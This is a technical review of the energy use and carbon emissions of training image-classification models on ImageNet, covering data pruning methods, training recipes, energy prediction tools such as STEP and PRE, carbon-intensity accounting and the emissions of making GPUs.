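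Run-to-run variation could produce such a coincidence, because there were only three runs of each kind. If two of the full-dataset ResNet-50 runs had matched the subset's speed, at 32.4 minutes per epoch, and the third had averaged 57.3 minutes, the mean would be the reported 40.7. Nobody can rule out a single slow run without knowing the spread between runs. Variation in the GPU's speed is a much less likely cause, since Swin-T's throughput differed by only about 1% between the two datasets.

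The most likely explanation is that the full dataset didn't fit in memory, so some files had to be read from a central store whose speed varied depending on demand from other users. Training on the full dataset with a memory limit of 254 GB and on the subset with a limit of 80 GB would test this. If caching matters, the full-dataset run should speed up and the subset run should slow down. If neither changes, repeating both at different times, in alternating order, would show how much the speed depends on the cluster's other users. Logging the amount of data read from storage in each epoch would make either result easier to interpret.

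If caching is the cause, a researcher can get the extra saving by requesting more memory, without discarding any images. At the subset's energy per image, a ResNet-50 epoch on the full dataset would use 0.353 kWh instead of 0.394, or 10% less.

### Choosing which images to remove

Wilson and colleagues measured energy on a random subset, but removing images at random reduces accuracy. Their claim that training can use a quarter less data with little or no loss of accuracy is based on two other studies, which chose the images carefully and didn't measure energy. The energy figures should still apply approximately to a carefully chosen subset of the same size, because a GPU does the same work for any image of a given size.

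He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty*, introduced a method called Dyn-Unc. It keeps the images whose predictions fluctuate most during training:

1. Train a model on the full dataset. In every epoch, record the probability it gives to each image's correct label.
2. For each image, calculate the standard deviation of this probability over every window of ten consecutive epochs.
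3. Average these standard deviations over the whole run.
4. Keep the images with the highest averages.

An easy image scores low because its probability soon gets near 1 and stays there. An image with a wrong label also scores low if its probability stays near 0. So does an image whose probability climbs slowly and steadily, because the windows are short. A steady climb from 0.1 to 0.9 over 300 epochs changes the probability by less than 0.03 within any window. The windows seem to matter, because with a quarter of the images removed, Dyn-Unc reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 75.05% for an earlier method that calculates a single figure from the first few epochs.

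InfoMax, from Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Pruning by Information Maximization*, looks for images that are both informative and different from each other. It tries to find the subset with the highest value of:

sum of the images' scores − α × sum of the similarities between pairs

The score measures how difficult or unusual an image is, and α, set to 0.3, controls the penalty for similarity. Two nearly identical photographs might both score highly, but the penalty makes the second worth less. Checking every possible subset would be impossible, so InfoMax gives each image a weight, adjusts the weights 20 times and keeps the images with the highest weights. It compares each image only with its five nearest neighbours.

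Choosing the most difficult images without regard to variety can give lower accuracy than choosing at random. When Tan and colleagues kept 10% of ImageNet using a score based only on prediction error, a ResNet-34 reached 12.9% accuracy. It reached 52.3% with a random 10% and 59.0% with 10% chosen by InfoMax.

| Images removed | Swin-T, Dyn-Unc | Swin-T, random | ResNet-34, InfoMax | ResNet-34, random |
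|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.58% | 79.58% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 25% | 79.54% | 77.82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 30% | 79.14% | 77.18% | 73.3% | 72.2% |
| 50% | 77.64% | 74.54% | 72.8% | 70.3% |

Dyn-Unc's loss at 25% is well within the variation between runs, which was about 0.2 points. InfoMax's gain of 0.2 points at 30% may also be chance, since Tan and colleagues say only that the standard deviation of each InfoMax result was below 0.85 points. Wilson and colleagues say InfoMax can remove up to 35% of the data without loss. Tan and colleagues didn't test 35%, but a straight line between their results at 30% and 50% gives an accuracy of about 73.2%, which is consistent with the claim.

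The InfoMax result doesn't show an energy saving because Tan and colleagues, to make the comparison fair, trained for the same number of steps on the subset as on the full dataset. With 30% of the images removed, the model went through the remaining ones 1.43 times as often. Each epoch was shorter, but the whole run used as much computation as training on the full dataset. InfoMax might keep its accuracy in a shorter run, but these experiments don't test that.

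Dyn-Unc is better evidence. He et al. list 300 epochs for their Swin-T runs and mention no extra epochs for the subsets, so removing a quarter of the images probably did remove a quarter of the training steps. However, they don't compare this with training on all the images for 225 epochs, which would save the same amount of energy without selecting images. Unless training on the Dyn-Unc subset gives higher accuracy than this shorter run, there is little reason to use Dyn-Unc to save energy.

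### When selection pays for itself

Dyn-Unc needs a full training run before it can remove anything. The number of later runs needed to recover that energy is:

runs to break even = energy used for selection ÷ energy saved per later run

If selection takes as much time or energy as one full run and each later run saves 24 to 33% of that amount, the savings offset selection after between 1 ÷ 0.33 = 3.0 and 1 ÷ 0.24 = 4.2 later runs. Wilson and colleagues estimate three to four runs.

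This assumes the same model selects the images and trains on them. He et al. mainly used Swin-T for selection, which takes more energy to train than a ResNet. The table is based on measurements by Wilson et al. and an assumed 300 epochs per run, so selecting images with Swin-T takes 210 kWh.

| Model trained later | Energy saved per run | Runs to break even, same model selects | Runs to break even, Swin-T selects |
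|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 24 kWh | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 39 kWh | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Swin-T | 51 kWh | 4.1 | 4.1 |

If the ResNets used as little energy per image on the full dataset as on the subset, training them on the subset would save only 25% of the energy per run. If Swin-T selected the subset, ResNet-34 would then need about eleven runs to save as much energy as the selection used, and ResNet-50 about eight. However, the selection run also produces a trained model, so selection uses almost no extra energy if someone needed that model anyway.

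If many researchers shared one subset, the energy used to select it would be spread over more training runs. Wilson and colleagues estimate that a version of ImageNet-1K with a quarter fewer images, published at the outset, would have saved 1.4 to 1.9 GWh of training and storage. The upper figure relies on ResNet-50's unusually large saving, whereas a 25% saving gives about 1.5 GWh. A shared subset might also reduce accuracy, because people would use it to train models other than the one that selected it. In He and colleagues' tests, a subset chosen with Swin-T lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for ResNet-50 and 0.13 points for ConvNeXt-T. Swin-T lost 0.5 to 0.8 points on subsets chosen with the other two models.

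A selection method that uses less energy would change the calculation. InfoMax takes about 16 minutes to process ImageNet-1K. Even if all eight V100s in Tan and colleagues' server ran at 300 watts for that time, they would use 0.64 kWh, less than two ResNet-50 epochs on Wilson and colleagues' machine. But the more accurate version of InfoMax also needs a scoring model trained on the dataset. The other version uses an existing public model and reached 72.8% accuracy with 30% of the images removed, 0.3 points below the full dataset. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) proposes another way to avoid a full training run.

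### The case for keeping all the images

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets contain more examples of rare cases and generally make models more robust when new images differ from the training images. They add that removing data can discard rare but important examples, which matters most in uses such as self-driving cars.

Average accuracy can hide this kind of damage. If rare cases make up 1% of the test images and accuracy on them falls by 20 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, about the normal variation between Dyn-Unc runs. Dyn-Unc may be particularly prone to this. He et al. found that many of the difficult images it removed were probably mislabelled, such as a cowboy boot labelled "buckle", but a correctly labelled picture of something unusual would get the same low score if the model never learned to recognise it.

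He and colleagues tested how well their models detect images from classes absent from the training data. The score was 21.98% with the full dataset, 22.51% with a quarter of the images removed and 21.85% with half removed, so removing data made almost no difference. This is mildly reassuring about unfamiliar classes, but the test doesn't cover rare examples of familiar classes.

Wilson and colleagues reply that using less data is not right for every task, and that careful selection can also correct a dataset's biases. They show this with coloured handwritten digits, where 99% of the examples of each digit share a colour, so a classifier can learn the colour instead of the shape. Balancing the colours in the subset reduced the problem. However, they knew in advance that colour was the misleading feature and could label every image by it, whereas nobody has a list of all the rare cases in ImageNet.

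A separate objection is the rebound effect, in which people train more because each run takes less energy. If each run uses 25% less energy, a third more runs cancels the saving. Wilson and colleagues largely accept this, and answer that efficiency has to come with deliberate changes in research practice. They want researchers to report energy use routinely, which would at least make a rebound visible. Few do so at present, even in this field. Of ten papers on subset selection that they sampled, three gave energy efficiency as a motive, but only one measured the energy saved.

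ImageNet is useful as a benchmark because everyone trains on the same images, so results from a subset are harder to compare with earlier work. Lowering the GPU's power limit can save a similar share of the GPU's energy without removing any images, which makes it the better first step for a single training run.

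## From one epoch to a whole training run

The energy used by a training run is the energy per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs. Common recipes for ResNet-50 range from 90 to 600 epochs. At the 0.394 kWh per epoch that Wilson and colleagues measured, 90 epochs use 35 kWh and 600 use 236 kWh, a much bigger difference than they found between models. A whole project can use many times more energy than its final run, because researchers also tune settings, repeat runs and lose some to crashes.

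### What longer recipes gain

The usual baseline for ResNet-50 is 90 epochs, which gives about 76.1% accuracy. The original ResNet paper allowed up to 600,000 steps of 256 images, or 120 epochs, which would use 47 kWh. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept the architecture and changed only the training. They blended pairs of images, replaced the loss function and the optimizer, and published three versions of the recipe, A1, A2 and A3.

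| Model and recipe | Epochs | Energy | Time on one A100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, baseline | 90 | 35 kWh | 2.5 days | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50, A3 | 100, at 160 pixels | 20 to 39 kWh | 1.4 to 2.8 days | 78.1% |
| ResNet-50, ConvNeXt recipe | 300 | 118 kWh | 8.5 days | 78.8% |
| ResNet-50, A2 | 300 | 118 kWh | 8.5 days | 79.8% |
| ResNet-50, A1 | 600 | 236 kWh | 17 days | 80.4% |
| Swin-T, original recipe | 300 | 210 kWh | 12 days | 81.3% |

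The energy and time figures are calculated from Wilson and colleagues' measurements, not measured for these recipes. The calculations assume that, at a given image size, every recipe uses the same energy per epoch. Heavier augmentation gives the CPU more work, so the real figures could be higher on a machine with few cores.

A3 has the best trade-off between accuracy and energy in the table. It trains on images of 160 by 160 pixels and tests on larger ones. A run uses an estimated 20 kWh if the GPU limits its speed, and 39 kWh if loading and preparing the images does.

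Beyond that, each point of accuracy takes more energy. Moving from the baseline to A2 gains 3.7 points and takes 83 kWh more, or about 22 kWh per point. Doubling the epochs from A2 to A1 gains only 0.6 points and takes another 118 kWh, or nearly 200 kWh per point. The two 300-epoch ResNet-50 recipes differ by a point at the same estimated energy, so accuracy doesn't depend on the number of epochs alone.

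A better training recipe closed the accuracy gap between transformers and ResNets. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) trained the ViT-Base architecture for 300 epochs with strong augmentation. The resulting model, DeiT-B, reached 81.8% accuracy. Training took 53 hours on eight GPUs, which would have used 127 kWh at 300 watts each.

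An epoch in the DeiT recipe covers only a third of the images in the dataset, because the recipe shows the model three altered copies of each image it picks. It still processes about 1.28 million images in total, counting copies, and the energy depends on that total.

### Energy to a target accuracy

Energy per epoch is a poor basis for comparing two models if one of them needs more epochs. Total energy is no better if they end up at different accuracies. A fairer method is to choose an accuracy first and measure what it takes to get there:

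energy to target = energy per epoch × epochs needed to reach the target

The 90-epoch baseline is enough for a target accuracy of 76%, but it can't reach 79% no matter how much energy is spent on training. Of the ResNet-50 recipes in the table that reach 79%, A2 uses the least energy.

Firmus' eight H100s used 1.53 kWh to train ResNet-50 to MLPerf's target of 75.9% accuracy, less than a twentieth of the 35 kWh calculated for the baseline. The model was the same, so the saving came from the hardware, software and training recipe together.

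A fair measurement of the energy needed to reach different accuracy targets requires complete training runs of different lengths. Most recipes reduce the learning rate over the course of a run, and much of the gain in accuracy comes near the end, when the rate is low. A 300-epoch run is therefore usually less accurate at epoch 90 than a complete 90-epoch run, so noting when a single 300-epoch run passes each target overestimates the energy needed for the lower targets.

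A model that needs more epochs can still use less energy overall. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that compressed models generally needed extra epochs to match the originals' accuracy, but one of the compression methods cut the energy per epoch enough to reduce the total. If an epoch uses 40% less energy, for example, the model can train for up to 1.67 times as many epochs before the saving disappears.

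Geißler and colleagues tested how much poor settings can raise the total energy use by training with 16 combinations of batch size and learning rate. With the same model and hardware, some runs used five times as much energy as the best one. A learning rate of 0.1 was too high for the models to converge properly, and 0.0001 was so low that they needed many more epochs. Runs continued until 40 epochs had passed without improvement, even if they had already reached the 80% threshold, so the totals measure energy to convergence and include those last 40 epochs.

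### When a few epochs predict the whole run

With fixed settings, every epoch involves the same arithmetic on the same number of images, so a few measured epochs are enough to predict the rest if nothing else changes. That condition fails in several common situations.

Some recipes start with small images and enlarge them later, so extrapolating from the first epochs underestimates the energy of the whole run. If a 90-epoch run spends 30 epochs each at 128, 160 and 224 pixels, and the GPU limits the speed, the run would use about 21.7 kWh at Wilson and colleagues' rate. Extrapolating from the first epochs would give 11.6 kWh. Measuring an epoch at each size avoids this error. Runs that begin with most of the network's layers frozen also need an epoch measured at each stage, because the GPU has less to do until the layers unfreeze.

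Early stopping ends a run when accuracy stops improving, so nobody knows the number of epochs in advance. The energy per epoch is still predictable, but a forecast of the total should be a range. Waiting 40 epochs for an improvement before stopping would alone use 15.8 kWh for the ResNet-50. Reguero (2025) trained a convolutional network on 12 image datasets and tested the effect of starting early stopping, layer freezing or lower precision at different epochs.

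On a shared machine, another job can slow down image loading or add to the CPU's energy reading partway through training. A GPU that reaches its temperature limit also lowers its clock frequency, which is called thermal throttling. A forecast based on the first few minutes, before the GPU heats up, won't include this slowdown. A log of time and power for every epoch shows either problem.

### Did doubling the epochs quadruple the energy?

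Cortes and colleagues trained their seven models for 40 epochs partly because, they write, energy use grows roughly in proportion to the number of epochs up to 40 but nearly quadruples between 40 and 80. This surprising claim comes from their earlier paper on fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with ODIR-5K, a set of eye photographs.

If the first 40 epochs use one unit of energy and all 80 use four, the last 40 must use three. Each later epoch would then use three times as much energy as an earlier one for the same arithmetic, and nothing about training a ResNet-50 explains that increase.

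Thermal throttling is an unlikely cause. A throttled GPU takes longer but also draws less power, so the time per epoch would have to more than triple. Another possible cause is a script that mistakenly adds up the energy counter's running totals after every epoch. If each epoch uses one unit of energy, the script computes 1 + 2 + 3 + ..., which gives 820 after 40 epochs and 3,240 after 80, or 3.95 times as much. But the same mistake would also nearly quadruple the reported energy between 20 and 40 epochs, where Cortes and colleagues describe steady growth.

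A disturbance during the 80-epoch run is a better explanation. Another job on the same GPU, slow shared storage or a different setting could all raise the energy of one run without affecting the shorter ones. One could check by logging the time and power of each epoch in a single 80-epoch run and comparing the two halves. One could also save the model after epoch 40, restart the program and continue. If the energy per epoch drops back to its earlier level, the cause is the software or the machine.

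The result is no reason to stop at 40 epochs until someone repeats it. Other long runs have not used several times more energy than predicted from the first epoch. In the Carbontracker paper's sample output, 100 epochs used 15% more than predicted.

### How the model and the machine interact

The most detailed study of predicting training energy for image classifiers is *Estimating Deep Learning energy consumption based on model architecture and training environment*, by del Rey, Cruz and colleagues (2027). They used a desktop with a small GTX 750 Ti GPU, a desktop with an RTX 3070, and a server with an RTX 3090. The main comparison covers MobileNet V2, NASNet Mobile, ResNet-50, Xception and VGG-16, which need between 0.2 and 10.5 billion operations per image. They used a sixth model, Inception V3, to test other settings.

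Del Rey and colleagues started the five models from existing weights and trained them on 23,807 images to classify chessboard squares as empty or occupied. They planned 30 runs for each combination of model and machine, with a ten-minute warm-up before each experiment and five-minute pauses between runs to prevent throttling. They sampled the GPU's power once a second with nvidia-smi and added an estimate for main memory, but left out the CPU. The GTX 750 Ti had enough memory for only the two smallest models, so the main comparison uses the other two machines.

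The headline result is that MobileNet V2 used 80.68% less energy than VGG-16, with a loss of less than 2% in F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. Both models ran on the RTX 3070, so the saving did not come from a change of hardware.

The saving is real but less general than it looks. Telling an empty square from an occupied one is easy, and four of the five models had an average F1 score of at least 0.97. VGG-16 is also an old and inefficient design. Torchvision's versions of VGG-16 and MobileNet V2 both get about 72% accuracy on ImageNet, so switching to MobileNet V2 doesn't reduce accuracy there either. Someone who already uses a ResNet-50 is unlikely to save 80%.

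On the desktop with the RTX 3070, energy per image rose with the number of operations. But on the server, ResNet-50 used less energy than NASNet Mobile, and Xception used about the same as NASNet Mobile despite needing eight times as many operations. Every model except VGG-16 used more energy on the server than on the desktop.

*How to use model architecture and training environment to estimate the energy* (del Rey, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives figures that help explain this. MobileNet V2 used 0.14 joules per image on the server and 44% less on the RTX 3070. It kept the GTX 750 Ti busy 94% of the time, the RTX 3070 56% and the server's RTX 3090 only 23%. For this model, the server drew an average of 149 watts and the GTX 750 Ti 28 watts.

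del Rey and colleagues conclude that the power of the GPU should match the complexity of the model. An idle GPU does waste electricity, but their data also allow another explanation. The server trained MobileNet V2 more slowly than the RTX 3070 desktop did, although the RTX 3090 is the faster GPU. Something else must have held it back, and slow image loading is the obvious suspect. In that case, faster loading might save as much as a smaller GPU.

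The choice of model still explained most of the variation in energy per image (85%), compared with 8% for the choice of machine and 7% for the interaction between the two.

In the tests with Inception V3, processing images of 224 by 224 pixels took nearly four times as much energy as processing images of 75 by 75, although the larger images have nine times as many pixels. Part of the energy per image therefore didn't depend on image size. On the server, giving a job 24 GB of memory instead of 8 GB reduced its energy use, but 32 GB didn't reduce it further.

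### Predicting energy with STEP and PRE

del Rey and colleagues then used their measurements to build two kinds of predictor. STEP, or Stable Training Epoch Projection, extrapolates from measurements made during the run:

1. Wait until the power settles. In at least 90% of their runs, this had happened by epoch ten.
2. Measure a window of stable epochs. Five were enough.
3. Project the result to the whole run, using one of two formulas.

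The formula for STEP-P uses power, and the one for STEP-E uses energy:

STEP-P: total energy = average power in the window × total training time

STEP-E: total energy = energy in the window × (stable epochs ÷ epochs in the window) + energy of the unstable epochs

Suppose the first ten epochs of a 90-epoch run use 3.80 kWh and the next five use 1.97 kWh. The remaining 80 epochs after the first ten are stable, so STEP-E gives 1.97 × 80 ÷ 5 + 3.80 = 35.3 kWh.

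Ten epochs is probably far too long to wait when training on ImageNet. The server's power and energy per image for MobileNet V2 imply a speed of about 1,070 images per second, so an epoch of chessboard squares took about 22 seconds, and ten took less than four minutes. If the delay comes from the GPU warming up, an ImageNet run should settle early in its first 40-minute epoch.

Pre-training Regression-based Estimation (PRE) is a statistical model that del Rey and colleagues fitted to their earlier runs, and it needs no measurements from the new run. The user enters the GPU's core count, memory and rated power, the computer's memory, the operations per image, the numbers of training and validation images, the image size and the batch size. The PRE-P version predicts the average power, which the user multiplies by the expected training time. The PRE-E version predicts the energy per epoch,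 which the user multiplies by the number of epochs.

del Rey and colleagues set aside 30% of their data to test the predictors. They compared them with the ML Emissions Calculator's rated-power estimates and with Green Algorithms, which also adjusts for how busy the hardware is and can include the CPU, memory and PUE. The table gives the root mean squared error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

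| Method | What it needs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| STEP-P | A few measured epochs and the total time | 5.5 kJ |
| STEP-E | A few measured epochs and the number of epochs | 8.0 kJ |
| PRE-P | Model and hardware details, and the total time | 30.4 kJ |
| PRE-E | Model and hardware details, and the number of epochs | 59.0 kJ |
| Green Algorithms | Hardware details, usage and the total time | 159.8 kJ |
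| ML Emissions Calculator | GPU type and the total time | 185.4 kJ |

STEP-P's error is 97% smaller than the ML Emissions Calculator's, and PRE-P's is 84% smaller. STEP should do well, since it measures the run it is predicting. Its low error is good evidence that energy use per epoch stays steady once a run has settled.

The result for PRE is weaker evidence. The data contain up to 30 near-identical runs of each combination, so if del Rey and colleagues split them at random, most test runs had close copies among the runs used for fitting. The study also included only three GPUs, which gave PRE little data on how energy depends on a GPU's specifications. Del Rey and colleagues say PRE needs more varied data before it can generalise. For an ImageNet run on an A100, measuring the energy used in a few minutes of training is much safer than relying on PRE.

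Carbontracker makes the same kind of prediction as STEP, but by default it uses only the first epoch. Anthony and colleagues tested this on medical images and found errors of 4.9 to 19.1% for energy, but only 0.8 to 4.6% for time. Most of the energy error must therefore come from power draw that hadn't settled yet. These results aren't directly comparable with those of del Rey and colleagues, who didn't test Carbontracker and reported errors in kilojoules, which can't be converted to percentages without the energy of each run.

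Monitoring more epochs should make the estimate more accurate. If the first epoch uses 13% less energy than each of the rest, averaging the first five epochs cuts the error from 13% to 2.6%.

### Tuning, failed runs and repeats

Papers usually report the energy of the final run, if they report any, but the whole project uses more. Suppose someone tries ten settings for 30 epochs each, loses two runs to crashes at epoch 45, and then trains the final model three times for 90 epochs. That makes 300 + 90 + 270 = 660 epochs, or 260 kWh for a ResNet-50. Reporting only one final run would give 35 kWh, about a seventh of the total.

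Few vision projects have disclosed how their total compute compares with that of a single training run. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), which describes a family of large vision transformers from Meta, reports about 22,000 GPU-hours to train the largest model once and roughly 200,000 GPU-days (4.8 million GPU-hours) for the whole project, or about 220 times as much. The total includes developing a new method and training several models, on a dataset about a hundred times the size of ImageNet-1K. For someone who trains a ResNet-50 with a known recipe, the ratio will be much smaller, possibly close to one.

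Smaller studies give some idea of the separate parts. del Rey and colleagues made 1,630 runs, 19% more than the 1,365 they kept after removing failed runs and those with missing or too few readings. Some runs finish but are still useless. The study's ResNet-50 had a median F1 score of 0.93 but a mean of only 0.83, because some runs did far worse than the rest.

Tuning can add much more to energy use than failures do. In Geißler and colleagues' tests, the worst of 16 settings used at least five times as much energy as the best, so trying all 16 must use at least 20 times as much as the best run alone. Such a search saves energy overall only if people later train the model many times. If a search uses as much energy as 20 runs at the original settings and finds settings that halve the energy of each run, it takes 40 later runs to recover the energy spent on the search.

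Better search methods reduce the number of trials. *Uncovering energy efficient practices in deep learning training* compares three ways to choose settings. Grid search tries every combination from a list, random search picks combinations by chance, and Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to decide what to try next. Bayesian optimisation was clearly the best.

Searching for a new architecture uses even more energy, because each candidate is a different network. *NeuroLGP-SM* (2024) describes a search on microscope images that uses a lightweight statistical model to predict how good some candidates are, instead of training them all fully. This saved an estimated 2.79 kWh per search, or 25%, which implies each search still used about 8.4 kWh. These figures come from the Green Algorithms formula rather than a meter, so the percentage is more reliable than the kilowatt-hours.

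## Converting kilowatt-hours into carbon emissions

Training a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs emits between about 2.5 and 155 kilograms of CO2-equivalent, depending on the electricity supply. Accounting rules can also change this figure, in some cases to zero. Manufacturing the GPU adds about a kilogram. Wilson and colleagues estimate that all ImageNet training from 2017 to 2025 emitted about 2,429 tonnes, but their count of training runs contains two mistakes.

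### One run on different grids

Emissions are energy times the carbon intensity of the electricity, and the energy should include cooling, through the power usage effectiveness (PUE). Training ResNet-50 for 300 epochs uses 118 kWh at the rate Wilson and colleagues measured. The next table uses four of the carbon intensities in their paper.

| Electricity supply | Carbon intensity | Emissions from 118 kWh |
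|---|---|---|
| Lesotho | 21 g/kWh | 2.5 kg |
| Sweden, 2024 | 36 g/kWh | 4.2 kg |
| World average, 2024 | 445 g/kWh | 52.5 kg |
| Turkmenistan | 1,310 g/kWh | 155 kg |

Location can affect emissions more than the choice of model does. A Swin-T run that uses 210 kWh in Sweden emits 7.6 kg, about half as much as a 35 kWh ResNet-50 run on electricity with the world-average carbon intensity.

These intensities are falling, at very different speeds. The International Energy Agency (IEA) gives current figures and a forecast in *Electricity 2026* (2026).

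| Region | Intensity in 2025 | 118 kWh run | Forecast for 2030 | 118 kWh run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 170 g/kWh | 20 kg | 90 g/kWh | 11 kg |
| World | 435 g/kWh | 51 kg | 360 g/kWh | 42 kg |
| China | 530 g/kWh | 63 kg | 415 g/kWh | 49 kg |
| Southeast Asia | 640 g/kWh | 76 kg | 615 g/kWh | 73 kg |
| India | 695 g/kWh | 82 kg | 585 g/kWh | 69 kg |

The research group Ember puts the world average for 2025 at 458 g, according to Down To Earth's *Clean energy meets entire global demand growth as renewables overtake coal*. That is 5% above the IEA's figure. Ember counts all greenhouse gases over the whole life cycle of a power source, according to Our World in Data's *Lifecycle carbon intensity of electricity generation* (2026), whereas the IEA bases its standard emission factors on the fuel burned at the power station and publishes upstream emissions separately.

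The difference between direct and life-cycle emissions matters most on clean grids. A solar farm burns no fuel, so its direct emissions are zero, but its life-cycle figure is 48 g/kWh because making the panels produces emissions. Wilson and colleagues mix the two kinds of figure. Their world average is the IEA's direct figure of 445 g of CO2 per kWh, which they label CO2-equivalent, while their country figures are Ember's life-cycle ones. This makes little difference here, since using Ember's 2024 world average would raise the 52.5 kg estimate only to about 55.5 kg.

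Careful studies can also use different figures for the same country and year. An earlier study used 57 g/kWh to estimate the emissions of training BLOOM, a language model, in France in 2022. Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, used 90 g/kWh for the same training. They think the lower figure left out power-line losses and electricity traded with other countries. The 118 kWh run would emit 6.7 kg at the lower figure and 10.6 kg at the higher one.

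### Average and marginal intensity

All the figures so far are averages, calculated by dividing total emissions by total electricity. Marginal intensity is the amount of emissions caused by using one more kilowatt-hour, and it depends on which power station raises its output in response.

Suppose a grid gets 70% of its electricity from wind and nuclear power, counted as zero-emission, and 30% from gas at 500 g/kWh. The average intensity is 150 g/kWh, so the 118 kWh run emits 17.7 kg. If a gas plant supplies the extra electricity, the marginal intensity is 500 g/kWh and the run emits 59 kg. On a windy night when the operator is switching off wind turbines for lack of demand, the marginal intensity and the run's emissions are both close to zero.

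Marginal intensity seems the better guide to a decision because it describes how emissions change if someone starts or delays a run. Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022) chose it for this reason in *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*. But nobody can observe it. Wiesner and Kao (2025), in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, note that markets, transmission limits and many separate decisions determine which power station responds to a change in demand, so providers have to estimate marginal intensity with statistical models. WattTime, which sells such estimates, acknowledges that they can't be checked against ground truth.

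Wiesner and Kao also argue that marginal intensity can lead people to use power at the wrong times. In their hypothetical grid, coal plants produce more power than people need between 3 and 8 a.m. because they can't slow down quickly. The marginal figure is high, which discourages use, even though the plants generate the surplus anyway. They would rather have grid operators publish the amount of surplus power, which would be more useful for scheduling, but only some operators do.

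The GHG Protocol, whose reporting rules most companies follow, bars marginal factors from location-based reports, according to Electricity Maps' *Guides and resources*. Electricity Maps has an interest here, since it sells average data and dropped its marginal data in 2025, but it quotes the rule directly. An average factor is the sensible choice for a published training run because readers can check it.

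### Hourly variation

Carbon intensity changes during the day as the sun, the wind and demand change. With hourly data, the calculation becomes:

emissions = the sum, over all hours, of energy in that hour × intensity in that hour

If a run draws steady power, its emissions equal its total energy use times the grid's simple average carbon intensity over the hours it ran. The 300-epoch run lasts 8.5 days, so it covers eight full daily cycles and the time of day it starts hardly affects the result. A single 40-minute epoch covers only a small part of one cycle, when carbon intensity could be far from the annual average.

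Pausing a long run when the grid's carbon intensity is high could reduce its emissions, but only if the paused machine uses little power. Suppose the intensity is 200 g/kWh for half of each day and 400 g/kWh for the other half. Running continuously emits 35.4 kg. Running only in the lower-intensity half emits 23.6 kg and takes 17 days. If the machine stays reserved and draws 145 watts during the pauses, it uses another 29.5 kWh at 400 g/kWh, which emits 11.8 kg and cancels the saving. Dodge and colleagues tested both pausing and moving jobs, and found that choosing the right region could reduce emissions the most.

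Average carbon intensity follows a fairly regular daily pattern, so scheduling around it is practical. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) compares two days in January 2023, a week apart, whose average intensity curves look alike but whose marginal intensity curves differ greatly.

Hourly averages are estimates too, so using them doesn't guarantee an accurate answer. *Investigating the Impact of CI-Source Sensitivity in Carbon-Aware Resource Management Systems* (Ferreira, Iglesias Blanco and colleagues, 2026) compared Electricity Maps with Wattnet, a European service that starts from much the same grid data. Over one day at five places in Central Europe, the largest gap between the two was 87.4 g/kWh, in Munich, or 33% of the Electricity Maps figure. The services differ in the emissions they assign to each fuel and in how they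 treat storage and missing data. In a simulation that placed computing jobs at the cleanest suitable site, switching services changed which site received the most jobs in 43.5% of cases. The 33% gap is a peak, so the gap averaged over an 8.5-day run should be smaller.

### Location-based and market-based accounting

A data centre takes its electricity from the local grid, but its owner may also have a contract with a wind farm elsewhere. Location-based accounting uses the emissions of the grid where a company operates, while market-based accounting subtracts for its renewable energy contracts, according to Trellis, a news site on corporate sustainability.

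If the owner has bought renewable certificates for all its electricity, the 118 kWh run on a world-average grid is counted as emitting 52.5 kg by the first method and nothing by the second, although the computer, grid and electricity are the same. Dodge and colleagues object that "purchasing clean energy is not the same as consuming clean energy." A contract may have the real benefit of helping to pay for a new wind farm, but it doesn't change which power stations were running during the training.

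Companies with such contracts have to report both figures. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes a proposal to keep both methods but tighten the second by requiring companies to match their contracts to their electricity use hour by hour. Suppose a data centre buys enough solar power to match its use over a year, but only 40% of the run's electricity coincides with solar output. The run's emissions would be zero under annual matching, but hourly matching would leave 71 kWh uncovered, or 31.5 kg of emissions at the world average. Trellis reports very low support for the proposal among respondents.

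Location-based figures are better for research papers. Otherwise a wasteful model trained by a company with certificates would look cleaner than an efficient one trained by a university without them.

### The emissions of making the hardware

Falk and colleagues took an A100 apart, measured its chips, and ground up and dissolved the parts to identify their metals. They estimate that making the 40 GB version emits 127.6 kg of CO2-equivalent, or 141 kg with delivery and disposal. The main chip and its memory account for about 82% of the manufacturing emissions. An earlier study of BLOOM had used secondary data to assume 150 kg, which is close to these estimates.

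One run should carry only a share of the 141 kg. Falk and colleagues divide it by the hours of useful work the GPU does in its lifetime:

run's share = emissions per GPU × GPU-hours of the run ÷ (lifetime in hours × share of time in use)

Spreading the GPU's manufacturing emissions over an assumed three years of constant use, or 26,280 hours, gives 5.4 grams per GPU-hour. The 300-epoch run takes 203.5 GPU-hours, so its share is 1.1 kg. That is 2% of the run's total emissions at the world-average intensity, but 20% in Sweden and about 30% on the 21 g grid, so estimates for clean grids need to include manufacturing.

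The assumptions about use can change the share several times over:

| Assumption | Per GPU-hour | 300-epoch run |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, always in use | 5.4 g | 1.1 kg |
| Four years, always in use | 4.0 g | 0.8 kg |
| Three years, in use half the time | 10.7 g | 2.2 kg |
| One year, always in use | 16.1 g | 3.3 kg |

It is optimistic to assume that a university's GPU is in constant use. If it is idle for as many hours as it works, the electricity it uses while idle adds more to the training run's emissions than its manufacture does. Falk and colleagues put idle power at 85 watts, so 203.5 idle hours use 17 kWh and produce 7.7 kg of emissions at the world average carbon intensity.

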